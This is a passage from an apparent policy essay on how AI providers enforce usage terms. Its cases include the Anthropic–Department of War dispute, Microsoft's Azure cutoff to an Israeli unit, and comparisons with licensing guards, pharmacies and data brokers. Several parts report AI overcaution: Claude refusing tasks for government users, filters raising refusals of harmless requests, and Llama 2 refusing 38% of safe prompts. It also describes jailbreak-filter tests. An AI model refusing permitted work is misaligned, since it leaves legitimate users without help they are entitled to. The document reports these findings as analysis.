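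The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) considered the other statute and reached the opposite result. It pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The majority concluded that the department could reasonably fear a future version would refuse something it needed. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

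The courts also disagreed about free speech, and different statutory wording cannot explain that. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, yet the department kept negotiating and acted only after Anthropic refused the term. This is good evidence that the department was not punishing Anthropic's general views. It is less clear whether the department was responding to the refusal or to the public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both.

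Michael's memo of 2 March is more direct evidence. In it, he gave Anthropic's insistence on its terms as one reason the risk had increased, and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as another. Judge Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The memo supports her conclusion at least in part, since a company's interviews do not affect how its software works.

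Neither ruling has ended the dispute. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the September decision lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Anthropic's products in defence work. Judge Lin's ruling struck down the other designation, the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, and several civilian agencies' orders to stop using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as continuing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases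 since 2018.

### What Anthropic can see through a contractor

Anthropic's two prohibitions were, in Judge Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic has supplied a model to the department or its main contractor, it cannot read prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. This lack of access helped Anthropic in the California case, because a company can hardly sabotage a deployed model mid-operation if it has no access to it. It is much less helpful to Anthropic as a licensor, because Anthropic would not know if the department broke the terms.

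The department's contractors know more. One of them, the data-analysis company Palantir, developed the command platform in which the military used Claude, according to The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War*. Palantir or the department may have records of what officers asked the model, but most of that work is classified, and a contractor that depends on the military for revenue has little reason to report it to Anthropic.

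Anthropic can ask an intermediary how a customer uses Claude, but that proved risky. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in a comment to one of the department's software vendors. The record does not show whether the executive's concern was about reliability, law or morality. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, and the company did nothing to stop the use. Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat, and the D.C. Circuit's majority thought it had left the department reasonably uncertain. A licensor that can't see how a customer uses its product has to be able to ask the intermediary, so a contract should name who may ask and who must answer.

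In June, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike took place on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) puts the death toll at an estimated 120 children. Amodei also said the military's use case did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

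Both statements can be true, but the second depends on the department's description of its procedures. The military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war using a platform that ran Claude. One officer approving them all would have had 86 seconds for each, while ten sharing the work would have had more than 14 minutes. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before, so neither figure shows how carefully anyone checked the school. Anthropic apparently didn't know how many people reviewed the targets or what material they saw, which, as with automated job rejections, matter more than a final approval.

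Amnesty International USA complained that the public still had no further information about AI's possible role in the targeting, and that Amodei had been quick to shift the blame to the military. It is not publicly known whether Claude contributed to the strike.

A provider is unlikely to get access to classified prompts, and a military has good reasons not to send them to a private company. The risk scores that Claude Gov already records could go to the department's inspector general, who could examine the worst cases and tell Anthropic only whether a breach had occurred. This would not give the company a veto. But the president can dismiss an inspector general, so some reports should also go to the congressional committees that oversee the military.

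### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft has enforced its terms against part of a foreign military, but only after journalists had done much of the investigating. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited this and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. An earlier review, announced in May, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

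In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's vice chair Brad Smith (2025) told staff on 25 September that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He did not name the unit, but the Guardian had identified it as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications.

Microsoft reached this decision without reading the recordings. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* quotes Smith's statement that the company never accessed the ministry's content and examined its own business records, including financial statements, emails and internal documents. CTech adds that these records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A cloud company that promises customers privacy still has billing records, and unusually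 large storage for voice recordings in another country is a reason to ask the customer about it. But Microsoft had those records before August, and seems to have checked them for such signs only after a newspaper had told it what to look for.

The 50 days between the story and the decision also gave the unit time to prepare. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* carries the Guardian's report that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the country within days of the story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel’s access to cloud and AI products* (2025) quotes an Israeli security official as saying the decision would do "no damage to the operational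 capabilities" of the military. That fits the report that the data had already been moved, though an official would probably say it in any case.

AP also asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not say. A banned unit can easily evade the ban if another unit can open the storage for it. Microsoft could have required the ministry to name the unit using each subscription, much as a reseller might have to name its customers.

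Microsoft kept working with Israel on cybersecurity, so Israel's defence ministry had something to lose by escalating the dispute. Microsoft also ran the service on its own servers and could switch it off, which Anthropic could not do with a model on the Pentagon's systems. The ministry also could not order American companies to stop doing business with Microsoft.

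## What stricter terms cost and how far the comparison holds

Enforcement cases describe only licensees that got caught, and most licensees never appear in one. Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 businesses and 200 of them break the rules. It follows up 100 complaints and finds 60 of the violators. Anyone who read only those case files would think most of the businesses broke the rules, when only 2% did. Clumsy violators are also easier to catch, so the files would overrepresent their methods. For example, Spokeo advertised openly to recruiters, and some of ChoicePoint's false subscribers shared fax machines. More careful companies may have done the same things without getting caught.

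A rise in enforcement cases is also hard to interpret. Irish Legal News' *Compliance activity by Private Security Authority reaches all-time high in 2025* reports that Ireland's regulator of security firms opened 28% more enforcement cases in 2025 than in 2024. The regulator also inspected 23% more contractors, and the extra inspections may account for much of the increase.

British figures need similar care. The Security Industry Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025) records 7,343 revoked licences, but more than 95% were revoked because the holder had lost the right to work in the UK, not for misconduct. Fewer than 370 were revoked for other reasons, compared with 507,300 active licences. The SIA also said, both in this report and in its answer to a freedom of information request, that it had issued 440 improvement notices to approved contractors that year. In January 2026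 it corrected the report's figure to 18.

### What spot checks find

The SIA's usual finding of 98% compliance fits two operations with published numbers. Sims, in *SIA inspections uncover public safety risks in night-time economy*, describes unannounced visits to 224 venues on one day in June. Inspectors made 450 licence checks and found six suspected cases of unlicensed work (1.3%) and an unstated number of lesser breaches. Security Buyer reports that 214 of 219 guards at 107 sites had a valid licence in an undated operation in West Yorkshire.

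Neither report describes a random sample. In 2024–25 the Security Industry Authority (SIA) based 43 of its 155 planned operations on specific intelligence and directed the other 112 at areas of risk, which should make the trade look worse than it is. But inspectors can also miss unlicensed guards. *SIA surprise inspections uncover illegal security in Brighton* describes visits to three venues where inspectors found nobody working without a licence but did find evidence of unlicensed work. Checking about 750 guards chosen at random would be enough to estimate a 2% breach rate to within one percentage point. That is little more than a tenth of the 7,054 people the SIA checked in 2024–25.

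Some guards should never have received a licence but would still pass a licence check at the door. Ireland's regulator examined 21,094 licences and revoked 355, or 1.7%, over fraudulent proof of training, according to The Irish Times' *Permits revoked for more than 350 people to work as security guards* (2026).

More importantly, the 98% figure leaves out the licensing gap for in-house guards. The Home Office's central estimate is that 106,000 of them in Britain have no licence, according to Professional Security.

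Test purchases from pharmacies have given much worse results. In 2004 the audit agency GAO reported on prescription drugs it had bought from 68 websites. All 18 Canadian sites required a prescription from the patient, but only 5 of the 29 American ones did. The other 24 relied on their own medical questionnaire or asked for no prescription at all. GAO did not choose the sites at random, and its results are weak evidence about local pharmacies. Still, the questionnaires were an early version of the telehealth forms through which many people now get weight-loss drugs. In the FTC's test of data brokers, 10 of 45 seemed willing to ignore the law, a result between those for pharmacies and guards.

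### Compliance among AI builders

The closest AI figures concern custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and publish in OpenAI's store. In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 755,297 of them and used automated scoring and human review to identify 2,051 that people were misusing. The researchers recorded only 28,464 conversations, so they cannot have tested most of the collection, and dividing 2,051 by 755,297 would not give the rate of misuse.

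Other researchers found violators by searching for them. *A Framework for Policy Compliance Evaluation of Custom GPTs* (2025) shows that typing "girlfriend" into the store brought up many chatbots that broke OpenAI's ban on romantic companions. A provider could run the same search in a minute, so the results suggest weak enforcement, but they don't show what share of builders break the rules.

There are better measurements for privacy. *Do No Harm?* (2026) found that only 73 (43%) of 170 medical GPTs that connect to outside services had a privacy policy that anyone could open. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystem* found that just 5.8% of such connections clearly disclosed what data they collected. Several collected passwords, which OpenAI forbids.

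These rates are far below 98%, but the tasks differ. A guard either has a licence or doesn't, while a builder has to write an accurate account of what happens to users' data, and many builders are probably hobbyists who have never done so. The results also cover only one store and may not apply to companies that pay for API access. There seems to be no published random audit of those companies.

### Patients who lost access

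Strict terms can seriously harm people who have done nothing wrong. In 2016 the CDC advised American doctors to avoid raising opioid doses to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day, or to justify the decision carefully. The advice was voluntary, but insurers, states and clinics turned it into a limit, and some doctors cut off patients who had taken higher doses for years. In 2019 the FDA warned that stopping opioids suddenly had led to withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide.

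Lagisetty and colleagues (2019) measured one effect in *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids*. They telephoned 194 Michigan clinics about an invented patient who already took opioids, and 79 (41%) turned the patient down. There seems to be no comparable count of valid prescriptions that pharmacists refused to fill.

Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied 113,618 American patients on stable, long-term opioid doses. After doctors began to reduce the dose, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal crises per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among patients whose dose had not changed. The study was observational, and doctors may have reduced doses for patients who were already doing badly, so the reductions may not explain the whole difference. Even so, licensors have good reason to consider how to withdraw access as well as whether to do so. An AI provider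 that shuts down a mental-health app overnight may hurt users who had no part in the breach. It could first require the app to refer them elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have counted the patients who lost access to compounded weight-loss drugs, and the continuing trade suggests that many still have it. The woman in Semuels's article would pay \$149 a month more for the manufacturer's version, or \$1,788 a year. Patients who can't afford the difference may lose the benefit of treatment. In a 2022 follow-up of one semaglutide trial, participants regained about two-thirds of their lost weight within a year of stopping the drug. But patients who switch to the approved drug get a product that the FDA has reviewed.

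### What licensing would cost guards

The costs of licensing in-house guards in Britain are easier to calculate. The licence fee rose from £184 to £204 in April 2026, when a temporary rebate ended, according to the Security Industry Authority's *SIA licence fee rebate ends in April 2026*. The table adds the Home Office's range for training. That range excludes bodyguards, whose courses can cost up to £2,000.

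| | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Licence for three years | £204 | £204 |
| Training | £220 | £350 |
| Total for each guard | £424 | £554 |
| Total for 106,000 guards | £45 million | £59 million |

For a guard who earns £25,000 a year, even the higher figure is less than 1% of three years' pay. That cost is much harder to justify for a student who wants ten shifts at a summer festival. Some in-house guards would also lose their jobs because they failed the check. The SIA refused 1.2% of applications in 2024–25 (2,427 refused and 198,219 granted), which would mean about 1,300 guards. Some of them should lose their jobs, but others may have an old conviction and years of good work since.

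### What AI customers lose

The best figures on the drawbacks of stricter AI terms come from tests of safeguards. In early 2025 Anthropic published an experiment with filters designed to stop jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous answers. The filters cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the cost of running the model by about 24% and the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million harmless requests. Those refusals would fall unevenly, since a filter aimed at chemical weapons will block chemists more often than other users.

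Cruder safeguards can wrongly refuse far more requests. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them. That model is now very old, but a provider that reacts to a scandal by widening its filters could repeat the mistake.

Usage policies can also obstruct people who look for flaws in the models themselves. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, so researchers who tested a model's safeguards risked losing their accounts. Vetted access programmes have since reduced this problem for some people. Anthropic approved the security researcher in about three hours, but an applicant without a public record might wait much longer or be refused.

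Identity checks probably exclude some small developers, particularly those without accepted documents or a registered company. No provider appears to publish how many applicants fail its checks or give up halfway. Providers could easily collect these numbers, and without them nobody can tell how many honest developers a check excludes for each fraudulent one.

Some customers will choose a model with fewer limits. Klyman suggests that a company's cautious lawyers may prefer a model with no usage policy, because the company then has less to breach. If so, strict terms could drive away some of the customers most likely to obey them. In 2025 the model router OpenRouter reported that role play made up about half of the use of open-weight models on its service. This is consistent with people moving to avoid restrictions on adult content, but open-weight models are also cheap, and the figures do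 not separate the two reasons.

### Testing the comparison

A hosted AI provider can see more of how its product is used than most of the older licensors could. A drug maker does not know what a pharmacy adds to a vial, and a credit bureau cannot watch a landlord read a report. An AI provider can count requests, compare accounts and look for the same reasons being given repeatedly, so the lessons about monitoring and about limiting how much an exception is used apply more strongly. They apply less well to cloud platforms, classified systems and customers with zero data retention, where the provider may see no more than a credit bureau does.

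The provider can also change or withdraw a faulty fine-tuned model for all its users at once, whereas after NECC shipped more than 17,000 doses of contaminated steroid, someone had to find every vial. This weakens the case for approving every modified product in advance, since the provider can correct many mistakes soon after discovering them. But correcting the model can't undo harm such as a fatal dose or a published home address, so advance approval still makes sense for products that carry those risks.

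AI companies have no legal power to enter a customer's premises, issue subpoenas or impose statutory penalties. They can ask for audit rights in a contract, but a customer that refuses an audit loses only its account. ChoicePoint and the pharmacy chains accepted new duties under government pressure, so the lessons from those cases are weaker for AI. Because AI companies lack these legal powers, they have more need to collect evidence that the customer doesn't control, such as test purchases and their own logs.

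However, the financial penalties that come from legal powers can be small. The Security Industry Authority took 27 cases forward for prosecution in 2024–25, which led to fines totalling about £6,000, costs of about £28,000 and confiscation orders worth £40,831. An AI provider could easily cost a customer more than that by closing one busy account. But the courts also handed down prison sentences, which no AI company can threaten.

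An AI provider earns more when a customer sends more requests. The SIA also depends on fees from its licensees, but each guard pays the same £204 however many shifts he works, and he cannot buy a licence elsewhere. The credit bureaus, ChoicePoint and the opioid distributors had the same conflict of interest as AI providers, so their failures are a better guide to AI than those of a pharmacy board. The conflict also strengthens the case for the kind of independent auditing that worked in Gujarat.

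Open-weight models weaken any remedy that depends on cutting off access. A patient refused by one pharmacist can try another, but both pharmacists are under the same law. An AI customer can move to a model whose developer has no usage policy, and Klyman counts tens of such developers. Strict terms should therefore achieve most where the hosted model can do something dangerous that freely available models cannot. Elsewhere they won't stop a determined customer, though they may still stop casual misuse and keep the provider from taking part in wrongdoing.

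Credit reports also differ from AI models as products. A credit report has a few obvious uses, so Congress could list the permitted ones and forbid the rest, which makes a new use illegal until somebody can argue that it fits a permitted one. Usage policies mostly list forbidden uses and permit whatever they do not mention, so a new use of a model is usually allowed until the provider notices a problem. Klyman thinks one of the best analogues is the 3D printer, another general-purpose machine, for which public libraries have written rules against printing guns. The lessons about exact lists of purposes therefore apply best to vetted programmes in security and biology, where an applicant asks permission for particular work.

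### Licensing the deployers

A state could license deployers itself. A licensing body could demand records, hear appeals and apply the same terms to companies using open-weight models as to those using hosted ones. It would not lose revenue by refusing an applicant. The state could also make buyers share responsibility. One measure in the Home Office's consultation would make it an offence to buy security from an unlicensed business. A similar rule for hospitals that buy AI tools would be harder to avoid than a form on a developer's website.

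The cost would depend mainly on how many deployers needed a licence. If an official spent ten hours on each of 100,000 deployers, the work would occupy about 590 people for a year. Licensing only the riskiest 5% would take about 30 people, but the legislature would have to define that 5%, and companies would have the same reasons as data brokers to relabel their products. Large companies could wait for a licence more easily than new ones. A licence also gives the government power over its holder, which may worry anyone who has followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

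### Liability for harm

A legislature could instead let companies deploy what they like and make them pay for the damage. Companies wouldn't have to apply for approval of harmless products, and they would have a reason to find risks that no regulator has thought of. Liability can also cover commercial products built on open-weight models.

The European Union is about to expand this approach. From 9 December 2026, its revised Product Liability Directive will apply to software, including AI, and can treat a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. Claimants will not have to prove negligence, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate someone unfairly rejected by a hiring tool.

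Liability is weakest where the harm is hard to trace or the company has no money. CVS argued that the government had not shown which prescriptions were unlawful, and an AI deployer could likewise demand proof of which of a model's thousands of answers caused a loss. A two-person company can dissolve before a court reaches a judgment. Providers may also try to shift liability to others. Klyman notes that Meta's Llama licences require users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use of the model, and more generally that usage policies shift responsibility to people who may be unable to bear it. It makes little sense to hold a vulnerable person who asks a chatbot about self-harm responsible for the answer.

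### Leaving limits to contract

The case for setting limits by contract rather than by statute is stronger than a list of scandals suggests. A provider can revise its terms quickly and write different ones for a hospital and a game studio. If Klyman is right, most business customers will comply with them. Customers can also reject terms they consider foolish, which nobody can do with a statute.

But the people harmed by misuse are usually not parties to the contract. A tenant wrongly rejected by a screening tool cannot enforce the provider's rule on human review, and may not know which model the landlord used. The provider and deployer can both be content with an arrangement that is bad for the tenant. A provider could let injured outsiders enforce selected clauses, but it would have little commercial reason to do so.

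Courts could give usage policies some legal weight without a licensing system by treating a deployer's breach of its provider's safety terms as evidence of carelessness. A landlord who ignored a clear requirement for human review would then find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. But deployers might look for providers with fewer written rules, and providers would have a reason to make their rules vague.
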